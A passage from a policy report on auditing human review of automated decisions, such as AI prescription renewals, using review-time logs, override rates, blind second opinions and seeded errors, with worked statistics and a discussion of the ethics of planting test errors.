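The four criteria match this report's definition of substantive review, except that the definition also requires the reviewer to use her time, qualifications, information and authority. Time gets the least attention, even though it is the easiest for an employer to take away. A doctor who is fully qualified, has easy access to the whole file and is free to overrule the software meets most of the criteria, but may still have only a minute per case.

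The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example of how little a legally adequate review can involve. A shop's software turns down a customer for a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the limit and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. That may be reasonable for a store card, but reviewing a prescription this way would leave out the examination of evidence that protects the patient.

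### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He compared what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed systems look safe, which helps agencies adopt them, and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

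In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates privacy in the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first, so reviewers like these wouldn't correct a discriminatory system.

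The same paper describes the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020, when students couldn't sit exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

One reply to Green is that people fail under particular conditions, which an organization can change. The child welfare workers who caught faulty risk scores, for example, could look up the correct history and were free to act on it. Another reply is that a right to human review has value apart from the errors it catches, because it gives a person who has lost a benefit someone to argue with. It is also unclear why institutions would do better than individuals, since a committee can approve an algorithm without reading the evidence, just as a doctor can approve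 a denial without opening the file.

The EDPS accepts that adding a person doesn't by itself improve decisions, but it would keep human oversight and add checks to it, an approach it calls "institutionalised distrust". Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it thinks the organization should treat the system as if it were acting alone, which is similar to Colorado's presumption.

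Green is right that an organization should have to show that human review works if it relies on that review to justify using a risky system. But it can do this without abolishing oversight, and the tests are not difficult or very expensive.

### Logs of time and overrides

The easiest evidence to obtain is already in the software. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft lists what an organization should record for each review, including who the reviewer was, when the review started and ended, what evidence was available, and what the reviewer decided and why. A good log would also show which parts of the file the reviewer opened.

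An auditor can start by checking whether the reviewers have enough time. Naito points out that review can be substantive only if the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the reviewers' total hours. The prescription service's 300 escalated cases need 60 hours of review a day. If a company with the same caseload employs four reviewers working eight-hour days, it has only 32 hours, so the auditor can tell without opening a file that the reviews can't all be substantive.

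A review time as short as Cigna's 1.2 seconds proves that the review wasn't substantive, but a 12-minute one may only mean that the reviewer left the case open while answering email. Better evidence is whether reviewers spend longer on hard cases than on easy ones, and whether they open the blood test results before approving a drug that requires them.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is even easier to misread. It depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (e), the catch rate (d), and the share of correct outputs that reviewers change (f).

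Override rate = d × e + f × (1 − e)

Very different reviewers can produce the same rate:

| Outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | Right outputs wrongly changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 12% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| 12% | 60% | 1% | 8% |
| 12% | 20% | 6.5% | 8% |

The first two rows describe a good system with alert reviewers and a poor system with idle reviewers. The last two describe a team worth its cost and a team that disagrees often, but mostly about the wrong cases. An override target of 8% would not distinguish between the last two teams.

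The override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can have caught. They can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they change, so this share is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If 12% of escalated outputs are wrong and reviewers change 1% of them, they catch at most a twelfth of the errors. The EDPS reports that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers could have caught every mistake if VioGén was wrong 5% of the time, but at most a quarter of them if it was wrong 20% of the time. Someone has to measure how often the system is wrong to know which limit applies.

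### A second opinion without the AI's answer

The auditor can estimate the error rate by giving a random sample of completed cases to a second expert, who has plenty of time and sees neither the AI's output nor the first reviewer's decision. For important decisions, the EDPS recommends doing this live, with two people assessing the same case independently.

The sample has to include cases where the first reviewer agreed with the AI. Utah's second physicians saw only the renewals that the first reviewers had questioned, so their reviews couldn't show how many mistakes the first reviewers had missed.

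Suppose the second experts differ from the AI on 15% of the escalated cases and the live reviewers changed only 3%. The live reviewers are most likely following the AI. But experts working blind will also disagree with each other, so some cases should go to two of them. If they differ from each other nearly as often as from the AI, the gap may be ordinary variation in judgement.

The second expert also needs facts that the first reviewer lacked, or the two may agree and both be wrong. For part of the sample, the second expert should phone the patient or request records from other clinics.

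Blind review measures real errors under real conditions, but it is slow. About 12% of the outputs in the queue are wrong, so a sample of 100 contains about 12 errors, too few to estimate a catch rate precisely. Finding 50 errors would take about 430 cases, or 143 hours at 20 minutes each.

### Seeding errors and counting the catches

Seeding errors is faster because the auditor knows where they are. Reviewing 50 seeded errors at the normal 12 minutes each takes ten hours of reviewers' time.

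The best seeds are copies of mistakes the system has made, taken from the blind sample or from complaints, with the identifying details changed, because errors that an auditor invents tend to be more obvious. The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. In a request like the lisinopril patient's, the AI recommends a 90-day renewal even though the latest blood test is two years old. Holding the renewal would count as a catch, and so would cutting it to 30 days and ordering a test, but approving it with a note to "monitor as appropriate" would not.

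If reviewers catch x of n seeded errors, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 95% confidence it is

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 errors, the square root is √12.96, or 3.6, and the interval is (31.92 ± 7.06)/53.84, or 46% to 72%. In the prescription example, reviewing the doubtful group is worthwhile if reviewers catch more than 40% of errors, and the whole interval is above that.

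| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Is reviewing the doubtful group worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | Can't tell |
| 25 | 15 | 41% to 77% | Yes, but only just |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | Yes |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% | Yes |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% | No |

The first four teams all caught 60%. A team that catches six out of ten could be excellent or could be wasting the service's money, so a test that small is only worth running to check that the method works. The interval of 46% to 72% is also narrow enough to decide between escalation and refusal for the very doubtful group, provided that reviewers do equally well there. The service should escalate those cases when refusal costs 200, because the whole interval is above the 28% needed, and refuse them when refusal costs 60, because the whole interval is below the 84% needed.

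An auditor should allow for bad luck when choosing the number of seeds. A team whose true catch rate is 60% has about a 59% chance of clearing the 40% mark with 25 seeds, 84% with 50 and 98% with 100. A hospital that plans to dismiss or retrain people based on the result should therefore use at least 100.

At the example's price of 20 per review, 50 seeds cost 1,000 in reviewers' time. If refusal costs 200 and the test shows that the team catches only 20% of errors, the service can save 4,000 a day by changing its policy, which recovers the cost of the test within a day.

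An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 40 of the 50 seeds are wrong doses and interactions, of which reviewers catch 28, and the other ten are missing blood tests, of which they catch two. The overall rate is still 60%, but the rate for missing tests is 20%, with an interval of 6% to 51%. The auditor should then seed more missing tests. There are also too few seeds to rank individual reviewers. If eight reviewers share 50 seeds, each gets about six, and someone who catches four of six could have a true rate anywhere from 30% to 90%.

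Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people find more errors when errors are more common. Adding five seeded errors a day to 300 escalated cases raises the share of wrong outputs only from about 12% to 13%, which should matter little. Adding the same five to 50 of the system's confident outputs would raise the share from 0.5% to about 10%, and the measured catch rate would far overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch in those outputs.

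A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of errors. The auditor also needs to know how often live reviewers override correct outputs, and can find this from the blind sample by checking what those reviewers did with outputs that the second expert found correct.

### The ethics of planting mistakes

The worst outcome of deliberately seeding an error in live work is that a reviewer approves it and it takes effect. Changing the AI's output for a real patient is therefore hard to justify, even if software is supposed to intercept the result, because the interception can fail. Using fictional patients is much safer. The EDPS describes the same approach in airport security, where software projects fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they found or missed them.

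Fictional patients create a practical problem that fictional weapons don't. A good reviewer may try to call about the patient and spend half an hour looking for someone who doesn't exist. The software should reveal the test as soon as she tries to call or order something, and record what she had noticed by then.

Seeds also take reviewers' time away from real patients. Reviewers are probably at their worst when the queue is long, so an audit that pauses seeds on those days will overestimate the catch rate. It is better to keep the number of seeds small every day and stop only in an emergency, such as a drug recall.

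Seeding errors also deceives reviewers and can make them feel spied on. Reviewers who expect punishment for every miss will start overriding correct outputs to protect themselves. These problems mostly disappear if the employer tells reviewers beforehand that some errors are seeded, reports results only for the team, gives each reviewer private feedback and promises not to discipline anyone for missing a seeded error. The warning may make reviewers more careful than they would otherwise be. That is an advantage if seeding is permanent, because the extra care lasts too. If the organization seeds errors for only two weeks a year, the results show how reviewers perform only during those weeks.

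These safeguards rule out basing individual bonuses on seeded errors, at least when the errors are few. An employer that wants to pay for accuracy, as suggested earlier, could instead use a separate set of old cases that reviewers know are a test.

Someone also has to remove the seeded errors afterwards. If they stay in the records, they will distort the service's statistics, and if the developer trains the system on reviewers' decisions, it will learn from every one that a reviewer approved.

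The ethical case for planting errors to test reviewers is strong wherever a missed error can seriously hurt someone, as long as the test cases are fictional and staff are honestly told about the testing. Reviewers still miss errors in organizations that don't test them, and the people harmed are real patients who never agreed to the risk.

### Outcomes, automated cases and refusals

Seeds test only for mistakes that someone has thought of, but following what happens to people afterwards can reveal others. If reviewers catch 60% of the 35 errors that the prescription service escalates each day, they miss 14. If one in 50 of those leads to a hospital visit that someone can trace to the prescription, the service would learn of about six a month. Six cases can't establish a catch rate, but each is worth studying and supplies a realistic new seed.

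Outcomes can also show whether overrides were justified. When a reviewer holds a renewal until the patient has had a blood test, the result soon arrives. If 95 of 100 such tests are normal, reviewers may be holding too many renewals. A normal result doesn't make any single hold a mistake, though, because nobody knew the result when the reviewer decided.

The audit should also cover requests the system answers on its own, again through blind review of a random sample. In the example, escalation is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 3.3%. If experts check about 90 automated answers and find no errors, the service can be 95% confident that the error rate is below that threshold. If a wrong output would cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.33%, and experts would have to check about 900 answers without finding an error to give the same confidence.

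The EDPS notes that sampling finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, does nothing for people whose cases fall outside the sample, and can miss a problem confined to a small group. It therefore recommends that samples represent different groups and that more cases be sampled where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Refused cases are the easiest to overlook because the service has no output to check. A clinician can decide a sample of them as if the system had escalated them, which shows how many people the service could safely have helped. Someone should also call people who were refused and ask whether they went without treatment. In the example, escalating the very doubtful cases becomes better than refusing them once 20% of refused people go without treatment. If 24 of 200 people say they went without, the interval is 8% to 17%, and refusal looks right. But people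 who don't answer may be worse off than those who do, so a result close to 20% should count as a warning.

### When reviewers fail the test

Before the test, an organization should write down what it will do in response to each possible result. Otherwise, a manager who sees that reviewers caught 10 of 50 seeded errors may look for reasons why the seeded errors were unfair.

The log of each missed seed helps identify the cause. If reviewers never opened the relevant part of the file and had cases waiting, they probably needed more time. If they never opened it on a quiet day, their pay or targets may be discouraging them from looking. If they read the right page and still approved the wrong output, the way the screen presents the AI's answer may be influencing them, and the service should hide that answer until they have decided. Training can also help, particularly if it includes examples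 of the system's failures, which reduced automation bias in research cited by the EDPS.

Giving reviewers more time usually means giving them fewer cases. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner may spend on each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion presumably doesn't make examiners less skilled, so the lost time is the most likely explanation.

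Suppose the prescription service's reviewers catch 20% of errors when hurried, but 60% in a trial that gives them 20 minutes per case. A 20-minute review costs 33 instead of 20. For a doubtful case, it prevents 30 in losses, which no longer covers its cost. For a very doubtful case, it reduces the expected loss to 133, compared with 200 for refusal. The service should therefore let the system answer the doubtful cases and give reviewers only the 100 very doubtful ones.

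| Policy, when a refusal costs 200 | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Hurried review of 300 cases, 20% catch rate | 37,500 |
| No review, very doubtful cases refused | 33,500 |
| 20-minute review of 100 cases, 60% catch rate | 26,800 |

The service has to test again after any change, and showing an improvement takes more seeds than showing that a team is above a fixed mark. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, the service needs about 100 seeds before the change and 100 after.

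If the catch rate stays below the break-even point after a serious attempt to raise it, the service should stop escalating those cases. In the example, it would answer the doubtful ones and refuse the very doubtful ones, immediately telling each patient it refuses where else to go and how soon. For drugs such as methotrexate, where an error does ten times as much harm, it should refuse both groups. Patients would lose a review that rarely helped them, and they would no longer take a signature to mean that a doctor had properly considered their case.
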